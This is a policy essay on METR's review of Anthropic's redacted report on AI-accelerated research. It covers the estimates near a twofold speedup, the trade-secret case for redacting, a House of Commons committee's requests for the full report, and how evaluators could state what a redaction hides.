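METR had read the private version of the report, and in November it publicly described how that version differed from the public one. According to Brinsa's summary of the comparison, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two rather than below two.

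The public statement was true as a best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold of 2. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 44 percent. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was 1.87, the chance would still be about 26 percent. A regulator might have wanted to know about a risk that size in August rather than November.

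It's hard to see how a rival could have used the missing sentences to train a better model, and Anthropic evidently didn't mind METR publishing them later. So trade secrecy doesn't explain why the public version sounded more certain. The writer may have just wanted a clear sentence. An outsider with access to both versions corrected the impression, which is good evidence for letting evaluators read what companies leave out.

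The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research, and METR thought the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who thought by November that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's "twice as fast" doesn't settle this by itself, because it compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while the company's September statement was about acceleration due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). With the same 80 percent share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate, near the top of METR's range, for AI to be doubling Anthropic's speed. This calculation leaves out the help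 AI was already giving before October 2025, and including it would raise the 1.7. The result is close enough to 2 that people need to see the definitions and the evidence, not only whether the company says AI has doubled its speed.

### Reasons to redact

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the information had commercial value and could help rivals work faster.

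The argument for withholding trade secrets is partly about safety. If AI is already advancing dangerously fast, publishing a recipe for faster research would harm everyone, regardless of Anthropic's commercial interests. The same reasoning applies to a method for making a pathogen. But a company that wants to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't separate the two motives. The evidence most useful to rivals is also likely to matter most to the public, since both want to know how AI is speeding up AI research. Although an evaluator can leave out most attack methods and still explain a risk, it can't explain the risk from faster AI research as well without describing how that research works.

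Readers also cannot assume that Anthropic would hide only bad news. ITHome reported that the company was preparing to go public at an expected valuation above $2 trillion. Investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, while a regulator might be alarmed. Anthropic therefore has mixed incentives about publishing the conclusion, but a fairly consistent incentive to keep the supporting details from competitors.

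METR is willing to work on these terms. It has written that developers should be able to share technical details with third parties who won't pass them on, and that it's reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. In the transparency principles it set out in October, METR asks for the right to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any findings depend significantly on what the company removed. It didn't endorse Anthropic's reasons in November. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

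Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but wrote that "if this is what it takes to get the report then so be it". This is the participation argument for grades, applied to a much longer document. It's more persuasive here than for most model tests, because METR could have learned very little about Anthropic's internal research without an invitation. But nobody outside the negotiations knows how much Anthropic would have agreed to publish if METR had pushed harder.

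In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks the bargain is bad. Writing in September, before the new policy, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

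METR (2026) publicly criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February report and still got closer access afterwards, but this is only a partial answer. It doesn't show that METR gets the right evidence into print, and Gyges's point about revocable authority still stands because the arrangement is voluntary.

### The House of Commons asks for the report

A legislature, unlike METR, can in principle compel a company to disclose information. Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. American courts can enforce a congressional subpoena, so Anthropic couldn't simply decline.

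The first known request for the unredacted METR report came from Britain. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Byrne asked for either the complete text by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

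White refused on the day of the deadline, in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious, but that the redacted information is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and didn't go through them individually. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and added, "This is a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

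Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. As of 5 December, that deadline had not passed. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinize AI developers. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

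The second request is much harder to refuse on White's grounds, because a confidential copy can help rivals only if someone leaks it or the committee publishes it. In December 2018, another Commons committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents, which it had made a visiting American businessman hand over the month before even though a California court had sealed them. But that committee had never promised to keep them secret, so the case is weak evidence of how a committee would treat a document it had accepted in confidence.

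The committee is also in a weak position to insist. Byrne's letters are polite requests, and although Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, they have little practical means of enforcing an order against a company whose records are in the United States. Even if the report arrived, the members would need help interpreting evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous.

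One compromise would be for the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, to read the full report and advise the committee. The institute could say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions cover only trade secrets. This would be ordinary layered disclosure, and the committee would have to trust the institute. But it would give the public a second opinion from people who don't need METR or Anthropic to approve what they write.

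### What a redaction statement can tell readers

METR's rule that it must be free to say whether redactions affect its conclusions has already been useful. Without METR's November statement, a critic might have found the public benchmark evidence thin and dismissed the conclusion, not knowing that METR had relied on something else. The statement also brought Anthropic unwelcome attention for the redactions. Both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa put them in their headlines, and Byrne could ask for the missing evidence only because METR had said it existed. California's law on redacted safety documents requires a similar description, but from the developer rather than an outsider who has read the original.

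The rule depends on what METR considers important. In May, METR reported no unmarked redactions that were important to its conclusions, although companies had removed details it found interesting. Another reader might have considered some of those details important.

A statement about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that was left out of the document, so a report with no redactions can still be missing most of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February report, had no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarized instead of publishing, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

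Redaction statements could make better evaluations look worse. Suppose one developer shows its evaluator 10 important pieces of evidence and allows all of them to be published, while another shows its evaluator 100 and allows 40. The second evaluator has to announce that the developer removed most of the evidence, even though the public gets four times as much. If that announcement brings hostile headlines and letters from Parliament, the developer may show evaluators less next time. Readers should judge a redaction statement together with the evaluator's account of its access, and evaluators should say when a developer refused a request.

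METR's published description identifies the subject of the missing evidence, but readers would also benefit from knowing which way that evidence pointed and how much it mattered. An evaluator could publish two estimates, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything it saw. Suppose METR had estimated a speedup of 1.6 from the public evidence, with a standard error of 0.3, and 2.0 from all of it, with a standard error of 0.2. If the public and redacted evidence were independent, and METR weighted each by the inverse of its squared standard error, as is standard, readers could calculate that the redacted evidence pointed to about 2.3. They would then know how much it had changed the conclusion, and the trade secrets would stay private. METR did something like this in May, when it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February report if that report had been its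 only evidence.

Readers still couldn't check whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. Another evaluator with the same access could, and so could the public if the redactions were lifted after a set time. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors by late 2027. Publishing them then would be too late to help anyone deciding how to respond to METR's findings now, but it would show how good METR's judgement had been and how much of what Anthropic removed could have helped a rival.
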